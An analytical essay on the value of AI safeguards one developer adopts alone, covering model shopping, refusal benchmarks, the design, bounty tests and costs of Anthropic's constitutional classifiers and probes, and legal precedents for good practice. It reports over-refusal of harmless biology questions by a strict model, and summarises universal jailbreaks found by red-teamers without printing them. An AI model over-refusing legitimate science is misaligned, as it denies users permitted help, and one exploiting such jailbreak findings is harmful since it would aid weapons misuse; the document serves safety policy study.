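# The wider value of AI safeguards that one developer adopts alone

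## What can a safeguard achieve if rivals do without it?

Companies that build general-purpose AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests, run filters to catch what the training missed, guard the models' files against theft and let outsiders test the models. Most of these safeguards are voluntary, and they vary widely between developers. A *unilateral safeguard* is one that a developer adopts whether or not its rivals do the same. Its value is debatable because someone refused by one company's model can try another's.

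Suppose developer A blocks its model from explaining how to obtain and grow a dangerous virus, while developer B sells an equally capable model with no such block. A's model refuses to help someone planning an attack, so they open an account with B. The safeguard has delayed the attacker by only a few minutes, although A paid for it and it annoyed some honest biologists.

Real models differ almost as much. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 questions about dangerous or easily misused biology to 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates ran from 5.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among four leading commercial models tested on one day in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.0% of the questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5%, xAI's Grok 4.20 68.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 52.3%. The researchers, most of them at the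 biosecurity organisation SecureBio, call an attacker's switch to a more permissive model "model shopping" and note that it takes no skill beyond knowing which models exist.

*Direct risk reduction* is how much a safeguard on the developer's own models lowers total risk if rivals don't change their conduct. *Indirect value* is how much the safeguard lowers risk through its effect on rivals, regulators, norms or timing. *Substitution* is the share of blocked misuse that moves to a rival's less protected model. In the example of A and B, substitution is total, so A's direct risk reduction is zero and only indirect value could justify the safeguard.

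In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described careful development as a collective action problem because companies may all prefer a safer industry, yet competition rewards each of them for moving faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now starts from the same problem. The policy is the company's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Some of those recommendations were once promises, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy change by GovAI.

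### Three kinds of unilateral act

The steps a developer can take alone differ widely. Askell and colleagues grouped the drawbacks of responsible development into four kinds: resources spent, weaker product performance, forgone revenue and the loss of a first-mover advantage. The size of each drawback depends heavily on the step taken.

**Protecting a released model** mainly takes resources and reduces performance. Anthropic says it will maintain a package that includes classifiers (separate AI filters that screen conversations), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find holes, and security controls. Marshall and colleagues measured part of the performance loss with 144 harmless biology questions, many of them deliberately close to dangerous topics. Most models answered more than 98% of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on the study's dangerous questions, answered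 76.3% of the harmless ones, and its mistaken refusals were concentrated among those closest to dangerous topics. But a model can become stricter without losing much performance. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous questions to refusing 73.5%, while its handling of the harmless ones barely changed.

**Disclosing information or admitting inspectors** takes staff time, gives up some secrecy and may embarrass the developer. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models but redacts details of its training methods. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company also committed "voluntarily and unilaterally" to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. These measures lower risk directly only when an inspector finds a fault and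 the developer fixes it, so most of the case for them has to rest on indirect value.

**Delaying or forgoing development** risks the developer's competitive position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its files. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. How much the delay hurts Anthropic depends on the value of being first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that late movers do better in many industries. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue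 or large parts of its lead for its mission, though as chief executive he is judging his own company.

### Why the direct effect is seldom zero

The story of A and B assumes a good deal about attackers. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, spelled the assumptions out. They were studying clauses that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival's comparable model lacks them, and they asked when doing so would leave total misuse risk unchanged. Given equally capable models, they listed three conditions:

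- Attackers know that the rival's weaker model exists and can help them. Williams and colleagues rate this questionable.
- Attackers can switch to it with little friction. They rate this questionable too, though they think switching is probably cheap in most cases.
- Attackers gain nothing by using the two models together. They rate this unlikely.

The same conditions decide whether a unilateral safeguard is futile. If any of them fails, A's refusal stops or hampers somebody.

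An attacker who doesn't know which product is most permissive may simply use the best-known one, where a safeguard can still help. This protection is weak and probably getting weaker, because SecureBio now keeps a public tracker of which models refuse. Switching is hardest when the alternative is an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download, because running it can take hardware and some technical ability. But a user who manages it is beyond the developer's control. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, can guard its own hosted service, but that anyone running the model privately can remove the safeguards.

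The evidence on combining models supports safeguards less than GovAI's verdict would suggest. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, or 95.2%. Marshall and colleagues found that adding more models raised the total only to 388, because every model refused the remaining ten. An attacker who does not care about the quality of the answers therefore gains little from a second model. The gain was larger among the four commercial models tested in July. Adding Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5 raised the number of questions answered by 9.3%, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered no additional questions. However, these figures record only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or usable, so they cannot show whether models with different strengths complement each other, which is the case Williams and colleagues had in mind.

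Capability matters as well as safeguards, because the least protected model is rarely the most capable. The best open-weight model in the BioTIER test refused only 47.1% of the dangerous questions, but open-weight models are less capable than those at the *frontier*, which means the most capable models at a given time and the developers who build them. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, found the same pattern in hacking. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network break-in, compared with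 28.5 for the strongest American models.

An attacker who is forced to switch models often ends up with a worse assistant. How much this protects anyone depends on whether the task needs the newest model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are about four months ahead and concludes that even the strongest safeguards "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are free to download. That conclusion is hard to dispute for dangers that last year's models already posed. For abilities that have only just appeared at the frontier, four months of protection has some value, but it lapses unless others act in the meantime.

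Safeguards can also address harms other than misuse. As Williams and colleagues point out, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or feeds a user's delusions does harm in proportion to the number of people who use it. Those people were not looking for the harm, and few of them will seek out a worse chatbot. A developer that fixes the fault protects its own users whatever its rivals do, unless the fix drives those users to a rival.

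Risks of losing control of a model add up across developers similarly. In GovAI's example, one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and a second such model could double it. If the two failures are independent, the combined chance is 1.99%. If one developer then cuts its own model's chance to 0.2%, the total falls to about 1.2%, even though the other developer has changed nothing. The gain is smaller if both models share a flaw that would make them fail together, or if customers leave the careful developer. Even so, the objection that "they will just use the other model" has much less force here than it has against a filter for weapons questions.

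### Four indirect routes

A developer's safeguard can lower risk beyond its own models in four ways. It can show that a measure is practical, which makes it harder for rivals to dismiss the measure as impossible or ruinous. It can provide working tests, known costs and recorded failures as evidence for regulation. It can change what the industry expects, so that customers, recruits or courts begin to ask why other developers lack it. And it can give defences time to catch up, if it slows the most capable models.

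The people who built these policies intended such effects from early on. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky argued that voluntary commitments would serve as prototypes for regulation and help build agreement around it. He also thought they could start a *race to the top*, in which developers match or exceed each other's safeguards. Amodei uses the same phrase for Anthropic's founding strategy. The argument for buying time is more recent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Karnofsky went on to lead the drafting of Anthropic's current policy, so both have a stake in the strategy they describe. Their essays establish what the strategy is meant to do, but evidence on whether it works has to come from elsewhere.

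### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how the direct and indirect parts compare. **Every number in this example is illustrative.** Suppose that AI-assisted misuse carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and that a quarter of this risk runs through one developer's models. A safeguard would stop 80% of the misuse on those models, but 90% of what it stops would move to rivals and do the same harm there. The direct risk reduction is

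1% × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.02 percentage points a year.

Now suppose that every developer adopted the safeguard. Blocked misuse would have nowhere to go, and the risk would fall by 1% × 0.80, or 0.8 points, forty times as much. The developer cannot bring that about alone, but its example might make it likelier. If the chance of universal adoption rises by five percentage points, say from 10% to 15%, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.8, or about 0.04 points. (Strictly it is 0.039, since the developer's own 0.02 is already in the bank.)

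Together, the two parts reduce risk by about 0.06 points. But the safeguard could also shrink the developer's lead and leave less careful companies in front. Adopting it makes the world safer only if the lost lead adds less risk than the safeguard removes.

The balance moves a good deal with substitution:

| Share of blocked misuse that moves to rivals | Direct risk reduction (points) | Indirect value (points) | Added risk at which the act breaks even (points) |
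|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.135 |
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.230 |

The result is just as sensitive to the guess about influence. If the developer's example raises the chance of universal adoption by one point instead of five, the indirect value drops below 0.01, which is less than the small direct gain.

The 1% is within the range that forecasters have given. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025, asked 46 experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had done by April 2025. In a related scenario the experts' figure was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% once they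 assumed both strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. That drop of 0.85 points resembles the 0.8 in the example, but screening accounts for an unknown part of it, and the experts also assumed that frontier models would have closed weights. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar level with a simple model in which AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. At that rate, lowering the yearly chance by 0.02 points would prevent roughly 280 expected deaths a year, and lowering it by 0.06 points would prevent about 850, so a safeguard may be well worth having even if it reduces the risk by a tiny percentage.

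Those are forecasts and models, however. Williams and colleagues explain that there is no firmer evidence because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. The BioTIER test measures only part of a safeguard's effectiveness. It shows how often a model refuses a plain question, but it did not include attempts to trick the model, and refusing a question does not necessarily prevent an attack. Nobody has measured the developer's share of the risk, how many blocked attackers turn to another model and how many give up, how far one company's example raises the chance that all will follow, or how much danger a lost lead adds. The answer in the example depends largely on guesses about the last two, and an optimist and a pessimist could each choose values that no existing data would rule out.

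## Can one developer show that a safeguard is practicable for all?

The worked example rests partly on a guess about how far one company's example raises the chance that all will follow. The simplest way for an example to have that effect is to disprove an excuse. The argument has four steps:

1. Rivals say that a safeguard is impossible, or that no company could afford it.
2. One company runs it at scale on a commercial product.
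3. The claim of impossibility is now false.
4. The dispute moves to what the safeguard costs and whether other companies could copy it.

Step 3 is secure, because a single working case refutes "it can't be done". Step 4 is much harder. A rival can accept that a filter works at Anthropic and still maintain that it would fail at a company with less money, a different product or an open-weight model. (Whether a court would accept that answer is a separate, legal question.)

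### The ASL-3 safeguards

The best-documented test of the argument is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides them into deployment safeguards, which make it harder to get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and security controls, which make it harder to steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy). Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections. It activated them because it could no longer rule this out and wanted to practise before they became essential.

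Classifiers are central to the deployment safeguards, and at first they covered only biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds them. The developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. For instance, it may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model then writes many sample questions and answers, both permitted and prohibited, and other programs translate and rephrase them. Smaller models learn from these samples to distinguish permitted content from prohibited content.

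In the original design, one classifier reads the user's message and another reads the answer while the main model is still writing it. The second classifier continually estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also more chemists with legitimate questions. If a new danger appears, the developers can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

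### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues set out to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. They chose this target because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. In their simplified model, an attacker without a universal jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

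Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to people who could make it answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the key detail as an unprotected model's answer. Nobody got it to answer all ten, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it unusable as a product.

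An improved version was far more usable. Sharma and colleagues tested it on machine-generated attacks aimed at chemical-weapons questions, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These results are good evidence that the method works, but the strongest security result and the acceptable overhead came from different systems. People had attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, while the lower-overhead version had faced only automated attacks and covered a narrower range of weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

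According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours in a public challenge that February trying to break a version of the classifiers that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. It held for five days. Over the next two, four participants obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, since an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic made no repairs during the week. Still, the result shows that the classifiers can be broken. By early 2025, Anthropic had shown that a company could make misuse much more laborious, with drawbacks that a commercial service might accept.

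### How the cost fell

By January 2026 the overhead was much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs, all built at Anthropic. Paid testers searched them for serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that drew harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Live traffic refused |
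|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, costlier classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving comes from running the more compute-intensive classifier on only some exchanges. If that classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the third design averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, because a classifier that uses about a third as much compute screens every exchange and passes on roughly 10% of them. The fourth design replaces the screening classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of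 exchanges, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the third design's average.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. So the saving in computation does not depend on anything specific to Anthropic's models.

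The headline figures depend on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in computing relative to the second design, which used the most computing of the four. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system's extra computing is roughly 1%, down from 23.7%, and that refusals fell by 87%. The 87% compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In the side-by-side comparison, the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for a fall of about a third.

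The improvement in security is also less certain than the reduction in cost. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak against the third design that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

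An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are most affected. Most people never ask about pathogens, so a refusal rate of 0.05% can still frustrate biologists a good deal, and Sharma and colleagues noted that wrongful refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The burden can grow again as models improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic launched its most capable model with almost all biology questions blocked and handed to an older, weaker model. The company said that the new model could give a would-be weapon maker significant help. In August 2026 it cut these handovers by about 85%, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, but continued to restrict work such as virology and toxicology.

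A rival that copies the classifiers can therefore expect to spend little on computing, but its refusal rate may differ from the first developer's, because that rate depends on how dangerous the rival's model is and how many scientists use it.

### What outsiders have confirmed

When announcing its revised safety framework, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible and that it had implemented them "unilaterally and at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The company has an interest in that conclusion because it wants rivals and governments to adopt similar measures. Outside evidence gives more support to the claim that the safeguards work than to the claim that their costs are reasonable.

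The British government's AI Security Institute tests models from several leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks in every system tested, which extracted answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. But the work required had grown. For biological misuse, experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The institute links such progress to added layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers and a training method at OpenAI. It does not name the two models, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to classifiers.

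The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also attacked successive versions of the classifiers directly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that one of their findings led the company to restructure the system rather than fix a single flaw. The testers had unprotected versions of the models and details of the defences, so they could search for weaknesses much more thoroughly than an ordinary customer could. This is a demanding outside test, although the account of it comes from Anthropic.

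Two findings from the British institute suggest that other developers could achieve the same without having the best model, though they would need to spend money and staff time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reported that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute attributes the differences mainly to the effort and resources that companies devote to their defences.

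Other leading developers have worked on similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a second one that needs more computing power examines them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is about probes for Google's models and draws on earlier work that used probes as a first line of defence. These examples make it hard to argue that the general approach suits only one company. A second company's refusal rate and computing costs, measured on its own customers, would be stronger evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues report neither for OpenAI.

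The claim that Anthropic ran the classifiers at scale also needs a large qualification. In August 2026, the company disclosed that the classifiers had never run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Many of the outside vendors who vetted the contractors also screened them inadequately. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing exercises.

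Few of the flagged conversations looked suspicious, but the safeguard left one route to the models uncovered for eleven months. Any company that copies the classifiers will also need to keep track of every route to its models, and the 1% figure for extra computing does not include that work.

### What a rival needs to know

One developer's use of a safeguard shows that it is practicable for a rival only if the developer has published the method and reported the costs honestly, outsiders have tested the safeguard, and the two companies have similar enough products and budgets.

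Anthropic has published much of the method. Sharma and colleagues set out the constitution for chemical weapons, the training process and how they graded attacks. They left out some details for security, and Anthropic's ASL-3 report also omits the specific weapons scenarios that the company considered most important. Some secrecy is unavoidable because instructions complete enough for every competitor to use would also help attackers. Developers could share the rest privately or through government testers, but this would make the demonstration harder for the public to check.

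The data on the burden of these safeguards are good for computing and refusals but sparse for everything else. The prizes totaled only $95,000 for the prototype test and $55,000 for the public challenge. But the papers do not give the cost of the engineers, the weapons specialists or the monitoring, or the revenue lost from customers who left because the model refused them. For the security controls, Anthropic reports more than 100 new measures and says that 5.2% of its employees worked on security and related tasks.

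Many of those controls were already standard at security-conscious organisations, so there was little doubt that they were practicable. A newer control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them out would take a thief a long time, during which the company might notice. Anthropic called its version preliminary in 2025 and said only that it expected the limits to become tight enough over time. The design is promising but does not yet demonstrate that such limits stop theft.

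Anthropic promises in its current safety framework to make a significant effort to match a competitor's measure if the measure reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. If companies don't disclose what their safeguards cost, neither Anthropic nor outside observers can tell when this promise applies.

### Smaller firms and open-weight models

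A safeguard that adds the same percentage to every firm's computing bill can still be harder for a small firm to afford, because some of its costs are fixed. Suppose that one firm spends $1 billion a year on running its models and another spends $10 million. At 1% extra computing, the first pays $10 million more and the second $100,000. But if building and maintaining the classifiers takes a team that costs $5 million a year, that is 0.5% of the large firm's computing budget and 50% of the small one's. The fall in extra computing from 23.7% to about 1% lowers the running cost for both firms, but not the cost of the team.

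Small firms could reduce the fixed cost by buying a classifier or adapting an open-weight model, but their protection might be weaker, since Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resisted attacks better. Probes require access to the main model's internal calculations. A firm that rents another company's model usually lacks that access, so it makes more sense for the company running the model to provide the safeguard. Anthropic's framework recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. This is reasonable as long as their models are well behind the frontier, but a small firm with a very dangerous model poses the same danger as a large one.

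Open-weight developers have a deeper problem, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its ASL-3 standard that a model may be unable to pass the required tests once its weights are public. Controls against weight theft also have no purpose if the developer gives the weights away. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

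Anthropic's results apply directly to the service that an open-weight developer hosts itself, but not to downloaded models, and they don't show how to protect weights that are already public. Such a developer is right that it can't adopt ASL-3 without giving up open release. The remaining question is whether a model with dangerous abilities should be open at all. Anthropic's success with a closed product is relevant to that question because it shows that the public can have wide access to a capable model without getting its weights.

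### Where one company's example runs out

Protection against governments is the hardest case. The ASL-3 security standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and states' untargeted attacks. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic and employees with deep access to the weights. Anthropic widened the exemption for insiders in May 2025, the same month it declared the standard met. It reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind involved many users with a jailbreak rather than one thief. That judgement about risk is defensible, but it means the claim that ASL-3 proved feasible refers to a standard that Anthropic made easier shortly before meeting it.

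RAND, an American research organisation, has described a much higher security level, SL5, intended to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. One reason Anthropic gives for no longer promising the strongest protections on its own is RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Anthropic's framework now lists even SL4, the level below, only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

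A company can build a better classifier by itself, but it has no comparable way to obtain a state's intelligence about foreign hackers or a state's power to vet staff. For safeguards that depend on such help, a single developer can show at most that the part it controls is practicable.

Failure can be informative too, but it proves less than success, which shows that a safeguard is possible. A company may fail only because it tried too little or chose a poor design. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic looked like evidence that strong classifiers were impractical, until the same team found a way to make them usable. A company that would rather not pay for a safeguard also has a motive to call it impossible.

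SL5 isn't yet a failed attempt in this sense, because Anthropic changed its policy before its models reached the levels that would have called for the strongest protections, and relied on RAND's assessment of what was feasible. It has since promised "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. If it publishes what it tried, what each attempt cost and where the defences failed, even an unsuccessful project could help a government decide which parts of SL5 to require from companies and which to provide itself.

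## How does one firm's measure become expected good practice?

Even after one firm shows that a safeguard is possible, a rival may decline to adopt it, and the law helps determine how risky that is. *Good practice* means the measures that a court or regulator expects of any competent operator in a field. A measure can become good practice before most of the field adopts it. A jury may decide that a firm without the measure was careless or sold a defective product. A statute may make the best performer's results the minimum for every firm. Or a regulator may require firms to keep up with the state of the art, which a single firm can advance. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from industries much older than AI.

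### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where ships could shelter, around midnight on 8 March. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. Judge Hand explained in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) that the barges had leaked and their pumps had failed, but the owners of the barges and cargoes also blamed the tugs for sailing on.

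Forecasts broadcast from Arlington had warned of stronger winds. One captain who received the morning forecast took shelter at the breakwater that afternoon, and three other tows followed him. The evening forecast predicted worse weather, but the crews of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed it because the tugs' owner had supplied no radios and their own did not work. Only one coastal line equipped its tugs with radios, and the rest left their crews to supply their own.

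*Case brief*, Whitney's handout for economics students, reproduces Hand's passage on radios. Hand argued that common practice is usually prudent but never settles what care requires. A whole trade can be slow to take up a useful device, so the courts must make the final decision. For some precautions, "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hand added that the tug owner could not even point to a common practice, since some operators had radios and others did not, so the court could at least say of the adopters that "they were right, and the others too slack".

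Because one line had fitted radios, its competitors could not argue in their defence that nobody did so. But its example was not enough by itself. Hand also found that a suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if the owner maintained it, and gave great protection. The court was satisfied that with proper radios the tugs would have received the forecasts and avoided the loss.

If the victims of a biological attack sued a developer whose model had no classifiers and helped the attacker, they could point out that Anthropic's classifiers need very little extra computing. But they would have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty of care, that classifiers would have stopped the attacker's requests, and that stopping them would have prevented the attack. On the last point, the developer could reply that the attacker would have switched to another permissive model, whereas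 the tug owner had no similar defense because nobody else was towing those barges. Substitution can therefore weaken the legal case against a company that lacks a safeguard.

Negligence law also applies only after an injury has occurred. The prospect of a lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would exceed what the company could pay.

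### A saw without a brake

In a negligence case the court examines how a firm behaved, while in a product liability case it examines whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. In product liability too, a maker's failure to use a safer design can count against it, even if its main competitors have ignored that design.

Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a flooring contractor in April 2005 when his left hand slipped into the blade of a $179 Ryobi table saw. At trial, he relied on Stephen Gass, the inventor of SawStop, a brake that senses contact with flesh, stops the blade at once and pulls it down into the saw. Gass had shown it to Ryobi in 2000. No major manufacturer had adopted it, but the jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. The federal appeals court for New England upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011).

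Massachusetts law asks a jury to weigh several factors together:

- how grave the danger is;
- how likely it is to cause harm;
- whether a safer design is mechanically feasible;
- what that design would cost;
- what disadvantages it would have for the product and the consumer.

Ryobi had real arguments on the last three. Gass estimated that the brake would add less than $150 to the price, but that could still have raised the price of a $179 saw by more than 80%. The brake would probably have made the saw larger and heavier, and wet wood could set the brake off by mistake. Ryobi argued that Osorio had to present an alternative that overcame all these problems. The appeal judges disagreed and left the jury to weigh the factors. They also rejected an industry group's argument that the best proof of feasibility is a product already on the market.

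Developers of open-weight AI models could borrow Ryobi's other argument, that Osorio was really attacking a whole class of cheap, portable saws. Ryobi cited cases in which judges had refused to hold one kind of product to the standards of another. In one of them, a court declined to require a Volkswagen microbus to protect its occupants as well as an ordinary car. The argument failed for Ryobi because Osorio had offered a specific alternative, and an expert testified that a saw with the brake would still be portable. The argument would be stronger for an open-weight developer because a classifier that users can delete is not an alternative design for a downloadable model, so a plaintiff would in effect be asking the court to condemn open release.

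*Osorio* shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer to a safeguard its main competitors lack. The appeal judges decided only that this jury had enough evidence, and the next jury need not reach the same verdict. A company could learn from the opinion that it might have to pay damages for leaving out the brake, but not how often.

### Rules that copy the best performer

A legislature can write the comparison with the best firm into law, so that it applies before anyone sues. Section 112(d) of the US Clean Air Act does this for factories and other sources of hazardous air pollution. The limit for a new plant must be at least as strict as what "the best controlled similar source" achieves in practice, and the limit for existing plants must at least match the average of the best 12%, or of the best five in a category with fewer than 30 plants.

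In an invented category of 50 plants, the best 12%, or six plants, emit 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. One of the two plants emitting 8 grams then installs a better filter and cuts its emissions to 2 grams.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions of the best six plants (grams per tonne) | 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Loosest limit allowed for new plants | 6 | 2 |
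| Loosest limit allowed for existing plants | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | 42 ÷ 6 = 7 |

If the regulator bases its limits on the later figures, one plant's filter lowers the emission limit for a new competitor by two thirds. It lowers the limit for existing plants by only an eighth, because averaging reduces the filter's effect.

Under the statute, the regulator considers cost when deciding whether to go beyond these minimums, but not when setting them. A competitor therefore can't avoid them by arguing, as Ryobi did, that the better design is too expensive. It can argue that its plant is not "similar" to the leader's, and the regulator may set separate standards for different classes, types and sizes of plant. A new filter may also take time to affect the minimum for existing plants, because the average on which it is based can leave out a plant that has only recently reached the most demanding level of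 control. The regulator also can't require measures that compromise patents or trade secrets, so competitors may have to match the leader's result without using its method.

Japan's Top Runner programme gives officials more discretion. It starts from the most efficient product on sale and sets a target for a later year. METI and MLIT, the Japanese ministries for industry and transport, say its standards take account of the most efficient equipment "and other related factors". In June 2019 the ministries set a new target for passenger cars. They defined the top runners as the most efficient 5% of vehicles in each weight class, according to ICCT (2019), a clean transport research organisation. The ministries gave manufacturers until 2030, 11 years later, to raise the industry average to 25.4 kilometres per litre, which is 32.4% above the 2016 fiscal year average.

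A manufacturer meets a Top Runner target if the weighted average efficiency of its products in a category reaches that target. As IEA's *Top Runner Programme* explains, this lets it keep selling less efficient products alongside very efficient ones. Averaging works for fuel use because a litre saved by one car offsets a litre wasted by another. It would not work against AI misuse, because attackers could choose a developer's permissive model over its strict one.

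A rule on the American pattern would fit AI better, but the regulator would first need an agreed measure of performance. Counting refusals would not be enough. In the test by Marshall and colleagues, the model that refused dangerous questions most often also failed to answer nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. If that model set the minimum, its rivals would have to copy its mistakes too. A workable rule would have to measure both resistance to attack and the burden on legitimate users. Unlike pollution, attackers change their methods, so the rule would also have to keep up with them.

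### The state of the art in the EU Code

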